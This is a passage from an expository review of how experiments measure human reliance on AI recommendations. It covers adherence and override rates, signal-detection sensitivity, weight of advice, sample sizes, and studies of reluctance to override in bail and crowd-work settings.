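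The adherence rate is the easiest of these to collect and the least informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study in which people judged 12 loan applications with help from a system that was right about eight of them. A participant who follows eight of the system's recommendations gets all 12 applications right if those eight are the correct ones, but only four right if they include all four wrong ones. An adherence rate of 66.7 percent is therefore compatible with accuracy as low as 33.3 percent or as high as 100 percent.

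The range narrows as adherence approaches 100 percent, because there are fewer overrides left to be good or bad. At 90 percent adherence, accuracy with this system must lie between about 57 and 77 percent. (The paper gives the lower limit as 43.3 percent, which looks like a slip.)

### More deference, better scores

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why a study should give separate rates for right and wrong recommendations. The 240 participants, who had all bought or assessed used cars, each looked at 16 listings from a German website and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. On the same screen, participants saw the verdict of a language model, GPT-5.1, which had examined the photographs and technical details. The experimenters chose the listings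 so that this verdict was right for 12 of the 16. Participants received a fixed payment and no feedback.

The experimenters wanted to know whether showing people more of the basis for the model's verdict would help them judge it. They randomly assigned each participant one of four interfaces. The first showed only the overall verdict. The second added two partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. The third showed the overall verdict with a written explanation, and the fourth showed all three verdicts, each with its own explanation. Sixty people used each interface, giving 960 trials per interface. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

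| | Plainest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 488 of 720 (67.8%) | 557 of 720 (77.4%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 105 of 240 (43.8%) | 85 of 240 (35.4%) |
| Appropriate reliance | 593 of 960 (61.8%) | 642 of 960 (66.9%) |
| Appropriate reliance if the system were right on 25% of trials | 49.8% | 45.9% |

People with the richest interface made more correct decisions than people with the plainest one, even though they caught fewer of the system's mistakes. They followed 69 more right recommendations and 20 more wrong ones, a net gain of 49 correct decisions. Right recommendations were three times as common as wrong ones, so following more recommendations, whether they were right or wrong, was bound to raise the score. Mishra and colleagues call this the *blind-adherence paradox*, a term from earlier work.

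The last row of the table shows what would happen with a bad system. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, then

appropriate reliance = p × (adherence to right recommendations) + (1 − p) × (corrective override rate)

With p at 0.25 and the two rates unchanged, the order reverses: the plainest interface scores 0.25 × 67.8 + 0.75 × 43.8, or about 49.8 percent, and the richest scores about 45.9 percent. The two would tie if the system were right about 47 percent of the time.

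This calculation assumes that people would treat a much worse system the same way. That is plausible over 16 trials without feedback, but less so in a long game where they could watch the system fail. Even so, it shows that a score for appropriate reliance depends on the error rate the designer chose, so comparing scores across games with different error rates can mislead.

A participant who followed every recommendation would have been right 75 percent of the time, which is better than the average for any of the four groups. Across the whole experiment, people overrode 30.5 percent of the recommendations. They had some ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, since they rejected about 39 percent of the wrong ones and 28 percent of the right ones. About two thirds of the overrides were still detrimental, mostly because there were three times as many right recommendations as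 wrong ones.

On listings where the partial verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised adherence to right recommendations from 70.8 to 80.0 percent and cut corrective overrides from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. On listings where they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. The experimenters had fixed the system's accuracy at 75 percent for both kinds of listing, so agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right, but participants apparently took it as confirmation. They had no way of knowing about the fixed accuracy, and in a deployed system agreement might be informative.

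### Sensitivity and willingness to override

The two conditional rates mix how well people distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones with how readily they override recommendations in general. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell a signal from noise, offers experimenters a way to separate the two.

In the model, each recommendation gives the participant an impression of wrongness, and the participant overrides the recommendation when that impression is stronger than some threshold. Wrong recommendations give stronger impressions on average than correct ones, but the strengths overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines *sensitivity*, written d′, as the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold, so a participant with a higher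 criterion needs a stronger impression before overriding.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this model to people who check AI-assisted work for false statements. Correcting a false statement is a hit, and changing a true one is a false alarm. In a decision game, the equivalent hit is an override of a wrong recommendation, and the equivalent false alarm is an override of a right one. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

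d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

With the plainest interface in the used-car experiment, H is 0.438 and F is 1 − 0.678, or 0.322. The corresponding z values are −0.156 and −0.462, so d′ and c are both about 0.31, by coincidence. With the richest interface, H is 0.354 and F is 0.226, so d′ is about 0.38 and c is about 0.56.

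Both sensitivities are low. Someone with a d′ of 0.31 who saw one right and one wrong recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. With a d′ of 0.38, the figure is 61 percent. The difference in sensitivity between the interfaces is about half its standard error, even if we generously treat all the trials as independent, so it isn't evidence that the richest interface helped people spot errors. The rise in the criterion is more than three times its standard error. People who saw more of the system's workings became less willing to override it, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they found it more convincing or felt less free to contradict it.

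Whether a high criterion is a mistake depends on the error rate and the stakes. The best policy is to override only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to arise from a wrong recommendation as from a right one. The formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* amounts to

β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of overriding a right recommendation / cost of following a wrong one)

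In the used-car experiment, three quarters of the recommendations were right and both mistakes were equally bad, so β is 3. Participants with a sensitivity of only 0.31 almost never see evidence that strong. Their best policy is to follow nearly every recommendation, which is why the more deferential groups did better. If following a wrong recommendation were three times as bad as overriding a right one, β would fall to 1, and the same participants should override about 56 percent of wrong recommendations and 44 percent of right ones. If it were ten times as bad, they should override nearly all of them. When people are this poor at detecting errors, the best policy is often to follow nearly every recommendation or override nearly every one, and modest changes in the stakes can switch it from one to the other.

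The sensitivities above are approximate because they come from override rates pooled across participants. Suppose one participant overrides 93 percent of wrong recommendations and 69 percent of right ones, while another overrides 31 percent of wrong ones and 7 percent of right ones. Each has a d′ of about 1. Their average rates are 62 and 38 percent, which give a d′ of only about 0.6. Pooling people with different thresholds usually makes them look less discerning than they are.

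The obvious remedy is to calculate d′ for each participant and then average, but that works badly when each person meets only four wrong recommendations. Someone who overrides all four, or none, has a hit rate of 1 or 0, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a trial to each count:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (wrong recommendations + 1)

Four hits out of four then become 0.9 and none out of four becomes 0.1. This keeps d′ finite, but the measure is still coarse. Going from two hits to three raises a participant's d′ by about 0.5, which is more than the sensitivity estimated for either interface. A statistical model that estimates all the participants together is better than pooling or averaging.

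### Scores that use a first answer

Participants in the used-car experiment saw the verdict from the start. If a game records a first answer instead, researchers can score only the disagreements, since, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer matches the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of this kind. In words, they are:

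relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / trials with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / trials with a right first answer and wrong advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. It estimated that people who disagreed with the advice adopted it 34 percent of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. People mostly stuck to their first answer in both cases, so the 80 percent alone is not evidence of healthy scepticism. The AI was right in about 62 percent of the disagreements, but on these figures people ended up right in only about 52 percent of them.

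Berger and colleagues also use signal detection, but they count following right advice as the hit. Sensitivity calculated from these averages is about 0.43 either way, while the criterion changes sign. It is about +0.63 in their version and −0.63 if overriding wrong advice is the hit, and both values mean that people tend to reject advice. Anyone comparing criteria across papers has to check which event counts as a hit in each.

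Comparing −0.63 with the 0.31 and 0.56 from the used-car experiment also doesn't show that the car buyers were more submissive. The −0.63 covers only cases where a person's own answer differed from the system's, so overriding the system only required keeping that answer. The used-car figures include all the trials on which people would have agreed with the system anyway.

The choice of trials can greatly change a result. Suppose a participant answers 100 two-option questions. The participant's first answer is right on 70 and the system is right on 80, with independent errors. Both are right on 56 questions, both are wrong on 6, only the participant is right on 14, and only the system is right on 24. The participant keeps every answer the system agrees with. When they disagree, the participant switches to the system's answer on 7 of the 14 questions where the participant was right and on 12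 of the 24 where the system was right.

Three definitions of overreliance describe this person's behaviour correctly but give different rates. The person followed 13 of the system's 20 wrong recommendations, or 65 percent. Counting only wrong recommendations that contradicted a right first answer gives 7 out of 14, or 50 percent. Dividing the same 7 by all 38 disagreements gives 18 percent.

Researchers use all three approaches. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten judged the final decision against the recommendation, much as in the four-cell table. Another ten scored only disagreements, using relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The remaining two sorted outcomes by whether the technology's influence did good or harm. If a participant starts with a wrong answer, receives right advice and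 takes it, the outcome is "appropriate reliance" under the first approach, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

Thirteen of the 22 studies reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so the literature has more evidence on people who defer too much than on people who defer too little. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people's answers matched the system's. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance in their appendix with all disagreements as the denominator. Because the papers don't all define overreliance the same way, averaging their rates would combine different quantities.

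The measured rate of overreliance can depend heavily on which cases are counted. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had teams of experienced quiz players at a trivia tournament agree on an answer, look at the suggestions of two AI systems and then give a final answer. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 percent of the 666 cases where their first answer was right. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI had backed the team's answer, so the team had little reason to change it. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed with the team, the rate was 12.9 percent.

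The same thing happens with underreliance. Teams that were wrong failed to take an available right answer in 3.9 percent of 998 cases. In 31 of the 998, one AI had repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer, and there the teams failed 64.5 percent of the time. Those 31 cases accounted for about half of all the failures. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, though a team has a fair reason to keep its answer when one AI agrees with it and only one disagrees. The 64.5 percent figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 31 cases.

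All of these measures count a wrong answer as a failure even when the person had weak evidence and sensibly followed a usually reliable system. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, an ideal decision-maker who picks whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, has the higher expected score given the available information. It also counts a person as following the AI only when the two answers differ. To use this benchmark, the experimenter must know, or estimate from the data, how the available information relates to the truth.

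### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, a participant can move part of the way toward the advice, so the response may not fit any of the four cells. The usual measure is the weight on advice from the weight-guessing experiment, also called *weight of advice*. It is the final estimate minus the first, divided by the advice minus the first. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) used it in three experiments in which participants estimated the number of people in a photograph.

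The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A participant who guesses 498, is advised 500 and settles on 510 gets a weight of 12/2, or 6. One who settles on 490 gets −4. Both changed their estimates by less than 3 percent, but a few such trials can dominate an average. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

Bogert and colleagues dropped trials where the two were equal, along with weights above 2 or below −1. These rules are sensible, but a researcher should set them before seeing the data because they determine which reactions are counted. The formula in their paper puts absolute values around both differences, which would turn the −4 above into 4 and make a move away from the advice look like heavy reliance on it. But their rule about weights below −1 suggests that they calculated the signed version.

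They also excluded 14 people from the first experiment because they had always adopted the advice exactly or always ignored it. That may be reasonable in a study of what makes advice more or less persuasive, but in a study of overrides it would exclude the most deferential and the most stubborn participants, who are among the people the experimenter most wants to find.

A high weight is good only if the advice is good. In the first two crowd experiments the advice was always the true number, so a weight of 1 would have been perfect. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice only slightly less weight than good advice, about 0.11 less when they thought it came from other people and a little over 0.14 less when they thought it came from an algorithm. An average over good and bad advice would have hidden this difference, so numerical tasks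 need separate scores for each, just as yes-or-no tasks do. Researchers should also look at the individual weights, because an average of 0.5 can mean that everyone compromised or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

### How many wrong recommendations are enough

The overreliance rate depends only on trials with a wrong recommendation, and a game with a realistic error rate has few of them. Researchers can make up for this with more participants, but several decisions from one person are worth less than the same number from different people, because someone who overrides once is more likely to override again. If each person meets m wrong recommendations and the correlation between two of that person's decisions is r, then

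effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Suppose 200 participants each meet four wrong recommendations, and the correlation is 0.3. The 800 trials are worth 800/1.9, or about 421 independent ones. If participants override 40 percent of the wrong recommendations, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 421) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

Treating the 800 trials as independent gives a margin of 3.4 points, which is too small. Doubling the number of wrong recommendations per person reduces the true margin only to about 4.2 points and also changes the error rate that participants experience. Doubling the number of participants reduces the true margin to 3.3 points.

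Comparisons between groups need even more data. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, but dividing participants into groups leaves fewer for each estimate. The used-car experiment had 240 participants in four groups, so each group's corrective override rate comes from 240 trials. Even if those trials were independent, the 8.4-point fall in that rate between the plainest and richest interfaces would have a margin of error of about 8.7 points. The 9.6-point rise in adherence to right recommendations comes from three times as many trials and has a margin of about 4.6 points. The evidence that people followed more good advice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they caught fewer errors.

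Mishra and colleagues found the same imbalance when they compared all four interfaces at once. The differences were statistically significant for right recommendations (p = 0.0008) but not for wrong ones (p = 0.22). Combining the groups gives stronger evidence of a decline in corrective overrides. People who saw the partial verdicts overrode 35.8 percent of wrong recommendations, compared with 41.9 percent for people who did not see them (p = 0.04).

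In their statistical model, participants barely differed in how often they decided correctly. Someone who overrides a lot gains on wrong recommendations and loses on right ones, so people with very different habits can end up with similar scores. Similar scores therefore don't show that each person's overrides were independent. The sample size depends on the correlation among each person's overrides of wrong recommendations.

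The share of correct decisions varied far more between listings than between participants. If participants judged a typical listing correctly 65 percent of the time, the model's estimates imply about 82 percent for a listing one standard deviation easier and 42 percent for one that much harder. The system was wrong on only 16 listings, eight with agreeing partial verdicts and eight with conflicting ones. Participants overrode 31.2 percent of the wrong recommendations when the partial verdicts agreed and 46.5 percent when they conflicted. When the researchers compared the eight listings in one set with the eight in the other, this 15-point difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.086). Adding participants would have made the estimates for these 16 listings more precise, but testing whether people react the same way to the system's other mistakes would require more listings on which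 it is wrong.

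## Telling reluctance to override apart from belief and inattention

A participant who follows a wrong recommendation may have believed it, never checked it, or disbelieved it but followed it anyway. All three cases count as overreliance in the four-cell table, but only the last is reluctance to override.

Belief and inattention are hard to separate because someone who doesn't check the evidence still has a belief. If they know the system is right 85 percent of the time, they will assume it is probably right this time too. They may then report the same probability as a participant who studied the evidence and found the system more convincing. The game therefore has to record whether people looked at the evidence, for instance by hiding it behind a button.

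To identify reluctance, the experimenter has to compare what a participant chose with what they believed and how bad each possible mistake would be. The choice is reluctant only if it goes against what those two considerations together imply. For example, a doctor who puts the chance of a dangerous illness at 20 percent expects a recommended test to find nothing, but may still be right to order it because missing the illness would be much worse than an unnecessary test.

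### When an error against the recommendation costs extra

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who follows a recommendation against their own estimate. In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Jailing is the safe action and releasing is the risky one. The outcome is bad if the defendant, once released, would commit an offence or fail to appear in court, and good otherwise. The judge can make two mistakes:

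c_I = the cost of the safe action when the outcome would have been good

c_II = the cost of the risky action when the outcome is bad

Let p be the judge's probability of a bad outcome after taking the recommendation into account. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × c_II, and jailing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. Release is the better choice as long as p is no higher than c_I / (c_I + c_II). If both mistakes cost 1, that threshold is 1/2.

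Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal cost, Δ_II, which the judge bears only after releasing someone against this recommendation and getting a bad outcome. It might be an audit, a hostile headline or private regret. To the judge, release now has an expected cost of p × (c_II + Δ_II), while the cost of jailing is unchanged. The judge is indifferent when

p × (c_II + Δ_II) = (1 − p) × c_I

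which gives a new threshold of

p = c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

With all three costs at 1, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A judge who sees a 40 percent risk expects release to cost the public 0.4 and jail to cost 0.6, so release is better. But the judge's own expected cost of release is 0.8, so the judge chooses jail. Without the recommendation, a judge with the same 40 percent estimate would have released the defendant.

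McLaughlin and Spiess call this *recommendation-dependent preferences*. The model is useful to experimenters because it represents persuasion and reluctance separately. A recommendation changes p if it persuades the judge, and changes the threshold if it makes the judge reluctant to override it.

The model also allows a penalty, Δ_I, for wrongly playing safe against a recommendation to take the risk. When all penalties equal 1, Δ_I raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. In many institutions Δ_II is probably larger than Δ_I, because people can discover a mistaken release but usually not a needless jailing.

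Institutions are one source of these costs, since a bad outcome is harder to defend if the decision went against a recommendation. The other source McLaughlin and Spiess propose is loss aversion, which can affect people even when nobody else sees their decisions. If people compare an outcome with what they would have got by following the recommendation, and feel losses λ times as strongly as gains, they behave as if Δ_II were (λ − 1) × c_II. If λ = 2, Δ_II in the example above is 1 and the threshold is again 1/3. Players may therefore be reluctant to override a recommendation even in an anonymous game.

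In this version of the model, the extra cost arises only from errors, so a judge who is certain that the recommendation is wrong will override it. Reluctance matters most when the judge is unsure. That is also when a recommendation is most likely to change the judge's belief, which makes the two effects hard to separate in an experiment.

McLaughlin and Spiess consider a variant in which any deviation from a "safe" recommendation carries a flat penalty d, even if it turns out well. The threshold becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II), or zero if that is negative. When d is larger than c_I, the person follows a recommendation they know is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess think this variant is less realistic for courts and hospitals, but the effort of writing a justification and the awkwardness of contradicting someone both take this form. A game can distinguish the two kinds of penalty by including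 some trials on which participants can be certain of the answer.

### Withholding some recommendations

If a recommendation distorts decisions, the designer can give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when judges are reluctant to override "jail", the algorithm should generally recommend jail in fewer cases. The algorithm can also withhold a recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that judges can use their private information without having to override a recommendation.

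In their simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. With all costs set to 1, a judge without reluctance makes mistakes in 12.5 percent of cases when the algorithm gives its best two-way recommendation. Reluctance to override "jail" raises this to 13.2 percent. If the algorithm can also answer "don't know", and its cut-offs account for the reluctance, the figure drops to 8.6 percent.

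Most of that improvement has little to do with reluctance. A "don't know" option would also lower the error rate of the judge without reluctance from 12.5 to 8.3 percent, because three possible messages carry more information than two. That is a drop of about 4.2 points, compared with about 4.6 for the reluctant judge.

A better test of the idea is the case of a judge who sees a detailed risk score and treats a high score as an implied recommendation to jail. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding some scores can improve this judge's decisions, even though it only removes information. Scores just above and just below the dividing line give the judge almost the same information, but only the higher one makes release feel like defying a recommendation. Hiding both therefore loses little information and removes the pressure to jail.

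The remedy works only if judges don't treat the lack of a recommendation as a recommendation. If they learn that the system mostly makes no recommendation when defendants are fairly dangerous, they will start to take its silence as advice to jail. The remedy also assumes that the judge and the institution agree about how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, as a strict judge and a lenient legislature might, some reluctance to override could bring decisions closer to what the institution wants.

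### Measuring the gap between belief and choice

The model suggests a procedure for each trial:

1. The participant studies the evidence and states the probability of a bad outcome.
2. The recommendation appears.
3. The participant privately states the probability again and can earn a reward for accuracy.
4. The participant chooses an action, knowing what each mistake costs.
5. The experimenter compares the choice with the one that the second probability implies.

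Existing experiments often include some of these steps but lack the one needed to distinguish reluctance to override from belief and inattention. The 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues did not record what participants believed after receiving the advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants did state a belief after the advice, but it was also their final decision, so there was no separate action to compare it with.

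That experiment does show how to reward honest beliefs. It uses a *binarized scoring rule*, in which a more accurate probability gives the participant a better chance of winning a fixed bonus, in this case $6. In the rule's usual form, someone who states a probability q of a bad outcome wins with probability

1 − (1 − q)² if the outcome is bad

1 − q² if the outcome is good

A participant who believes the risk is 40 percent has a 76 percent chance of winning if they say so. If they say 60 percent, to make their belief fit a "safe" recommendation, the chance is 72 percent. Honesty always gives the best chance, but this lie lowers the chance by only 4 percentage points, worth 24 cents of a $6 bonus, and only if the computer happens to pick that answer for payment. Someone embarrassed to disagree with the system might well accept that loss.

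Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that detailed information about the bonus formula led people to report less truthfully. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* cites this finding, and its experimenters therefore told participants only that truthful answers would maximise their chance of the bonus, and offered the details afterwards.

Keeping stated beliefs private matters for a similar reason. If participants are reluctant to override because they don't want to be seen to disagree, they will probably adjust their stated beliefs too when the same audience can see them. The gap between belief and choice would then disappear from the data even though the social pressure remained. It is also safer to pay for either the belief or the choice on each trial, picked at random, because participants paid for both can use one to hedge against the other.

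### The group without a recommendation

Even without a recommendation, people don't always choose what their stated beliefs imply. They misjudge probabilities, click the wrong button or dislike risk. Some participants therefore need to make the same decisions without a recommendation, so the experimenter knows how common such contradictions are in its absence.

Comparing the total number of contradictions in the two groups isn't enough to show reluctance to override. Suppose that both mistakes carry the same penalty and that, without a recommendation, people who state a 20 percent risk take the safe action 5 percent of the time, while people who state a 45 percent risk take it 40 percent of the time. A recommendation to take the safe action then persuades many participants to raise their estimate from 20 to 45 percent. Contradictions become much more common, although nobody has become reluctant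 to override, because these participants' estimates are now closer to 50 percent, where the choice is difficult and small errors can change it.

The fair comparison is between people who state the same belief. If those who state a belief of 45 percent take the safe action 60 percent of the time with the recommendation and 40 percent of the time without it, the 20-point difference estimates their reluctance to override. The estimate depends on accurate stated beliefs, because a participant who is more persuaded by the recommendation than they admit will also look reluctant.

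With enough trials, the experimenter can estimate the probability at which people switch from the risky action to the safe one. Suppose that participants switch at 45 percent without a recommendation and at 33 percent with one, and that c_I is 1. They behave as if the risky mistake cost about 1.22 without the recommendation and 2 with it, so the recommendation adds about 0.78. Without the comparison group, the experimenter would have assumed a starting threshold of 50 percent and estimated the added cost at 1, wrongly counting general caution as reluctance to override.

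### Making overrides visible, costly or subject to justification

An experimenter can also try to create reluctance. In one group an observer sees every override, in another participants lose points for overriding, and in a third they have to write a reason for each override. None of these treatments gives participants new information about whether the recommendation is right. If their beliefs stay the same while they follow more recommendations, the treatment has changed their threshold for overriding. If their beliefs change as well, the treatment may have made them check the evidence more carefully.

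The way a game discourages overrides should match the theory being tested. A penalty that applies only when the override proves wrong imitates Δ_II, and it doesn't deter participants who are certain they are right. A fee for every override imitates the flat cost. So does requiring a written reason, because participants have to write one even when they are right.

Visibility doesn't always push people toward the recommendation. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images. The workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. A human resources specialist would later evaluate them, and the best would receive an offer of more work at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed their answer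 to match the AI.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when their reliance was private and in 26.2 percent when it was visible. When it was visible, their final accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent, and they spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right. They also became no better at choosing when to switch. They gave up correct answers to avoid looking dependent, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task.

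Almog's workers were reluctant to follow the AI rather than to override it, presumably because the specialist would see agreement with it as the choice that needed explaining. A designer who makes decisions visible should therefore specify exactly what the observer sees and is likely to think of it, because telling participants only that someone is watching could push them toward either following or overriding the AI.

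### Does asking for a belief change the choice?

Asking participants for their judgments probably changes their decisions. Asking for a first answer tends to reduce adherence, and the question after the recommendation could also have an effect, since it may prompt participants to look at evidence they would have ignored. A participant who has just stated a 40 percent risk may feel obliged to act on it. Participants may also state a higher risk because they already intend to follow the recommendation.

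Consistency of either sort shrinks the gap between belief and choice, so the procedure could miss some reluctance. But the question can also create reluctance. A participant who would have followed the recommendation without thinking now notices that it looks wrong, but follows it anyway because disagreeing feels awkward. The experimenter then records reluctance that the question itself produced in an otherwise inattentive participant.

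Asking about beliefs after the choice avoids disturbing it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a lie-detection experiment with an AI adviser. The experimenters waited until the exit questionnaire to ask participants how many of the AI's five guesses they thought were correct, and paid a flat 50 cents for the questionnaire. They also ran modified treatments that collected these beliefs in a second way, using the same wording, to check whether the answers differed.

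A question at the end can show whether participants thought well of the adviser in general, but not what they believed about one recommendation when they accepted it. By then they may also be adjusting their opinion to fit what they did. The best solution is to randomise whether and when participants are asked, so that some state a belief before choosing, some afterwards and some never. If all three groups follow the recommendations equally often, asking probably did little to distort their choices. If they differ, the group that was never asked gives the better estimate of overall adherence, and the other groups' answers help to explain it.

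### Following advice that is obviously wrong

Another way to rule out persuasion is to use a task so easy that participants can hardly doubt their own answer. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, did this in four studies with 1,445 online crowd workers. They borrowed the set-up from research on social conformity, in which people hear others give a plainly wrong answer before giving their own. The workers classified simple images, which they could do perfectly without help, and received AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong. A substantial share of the workers followed the wrong recommendations.

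Liel and Zalmanson reported initial results from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), where misleading advice was persuasive even compared with advice that seemed to come from a crowd. Their 2023 conference paper, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, covers three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed erroneous recommendations on 8.8 to 26.5 percent of tasks. Workers conformed more to algorithmic recommendations than to identical ones from humans.

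Liel and Zalmanson explain this by *normative pressure*, meaning that people see the algorithm as having a legitimate place in the work and feel they ought to go along with it. They measured this pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. In a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third, this discomfort statistically accounted for part of the tendency to follow wrong advice.

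This is some of the best evidence that reluctance exists, because it combines an obvious error with a direct measure of unease. But the unease could have different causes. One worker may be sure that the AI is wrong and dislike contradicting it. Another may be partly persuaded, and uncomfortable because they wonder whether they have misread the image or misunderstood the instructions. Even people who do a task perfectly when left alone may become less certain once a supposedly competent system disagrees. A rating of discomfort can't distinguish the two workers, but a private, rewarded statement of belief might.

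Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. Inattention fits this finding well, because people take more care over decisions that matter. If workers conformed simply because they feared blame, we would expect them to conform more when the stakes were high, since serious mistakes usually attract more blame.

Reluctance fits it too, provided the discomfort doesn't grow with the stakes. Suppose Δ_II stays at 1 while the cost of each mistake rises from 1 to 5. The threshold moves from 1/3 to 5/11, or about 45 percent, much closer to the 50 percent that the costs alone imply. If reluctance came from loss aversion, Δ_II would rise with the stakes and the threshold would stay at 1/3.

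If the workers really were certain, a fixed reluctance to override fits even better. A person who is certain sees no risk of error in overriding, so an extra aversion to errors made that way shouldn't affect them. A fixed reluctance should, whenever it is stronger than their wish to avoid a wrong answer. Crowd workers labelling images of no apparent importance have little reason to avoid a wrong answer, so slight awkwardness about overriding could be enough to stop them. They have more reason to override once the labels seem to matter. This explanation covers both of Liel and Zalmanson's main findings, though so does a mixture of inattention and self-doubt.

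If reluctance to override disappears when decisions seem important, as this result suggests, an online game with trivial stakes will make people look more reluctant than they are when the stakes are high.

### Testing the fear-of-blame explanation

The most common explanation of reluctance to override an algorithm outside the laboratory is fear of blame. If a judge releases someone whom the algorithm rated dangerous and that person commits a crime, the judge has to explain why they ignored the warning. When a judge follows the algorithm and the decision turns out badly, some of the blame may fall on whoever designed it.

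Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tests this with bail decisions in Kentucky. A pretrial officer would phone a judge, describe the case and perhaps mention the defendant's risk level, which a simple points formula had rated low, moderate or high. The judge decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The formula stayed the same, and high-risk cases received no recommendation.

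Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the new recommendations, so the recommendations should have changed nothing if they work only by informing judges about risk. If they also reduce the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, release without money bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Across about 131,000 cases, the release rate for these defendants rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

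The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so the effect of the recommendation is harder to isolate. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation by itself raised the rate of lenient decisions near the boundary between moderate and high risk by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. The starting rate there was 16 percent, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent.

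Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the formula's risk factors. Any judge could see they were low-risk, so judges learned almost nothing from the label. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk, but weaker evidence that judges feared blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and a judge might have accepted its view that the courts were demanding money bail too often. That judge would have followed the recommendation because they had changed their mind about the right decision, not because they were reluctant to override it. Effort is an unlikely explanation for so large an effect, because overriding only required the judge to give a reason, which could be as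 short as "flight risk". It can't be ruled out, though, since the call lasted only a few minutes.

Albright infers the role of liability from the pattern of decisions, since court records don't contain judges' beliefs or worries. In an abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright says more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". That cost could be blame, effort or disagreement with the legislature.

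Elections test the effect of public pressure more directly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. These judges probably did not find the algorithm more convincing for only a few weeks. But a judge who fears the voters has good reason to detain defendants who look dangerous, whether or not an algorithm recommends it, so the extra adherence may be ordinary caution before an election.

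Both studies examine how judges behave. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked whether the public assigns blame in the way that judges are supposed to fear. In their preregistered survey experiments, respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others the judge follows a recommendation of probation or overrides a recommendation of prison, which comes from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

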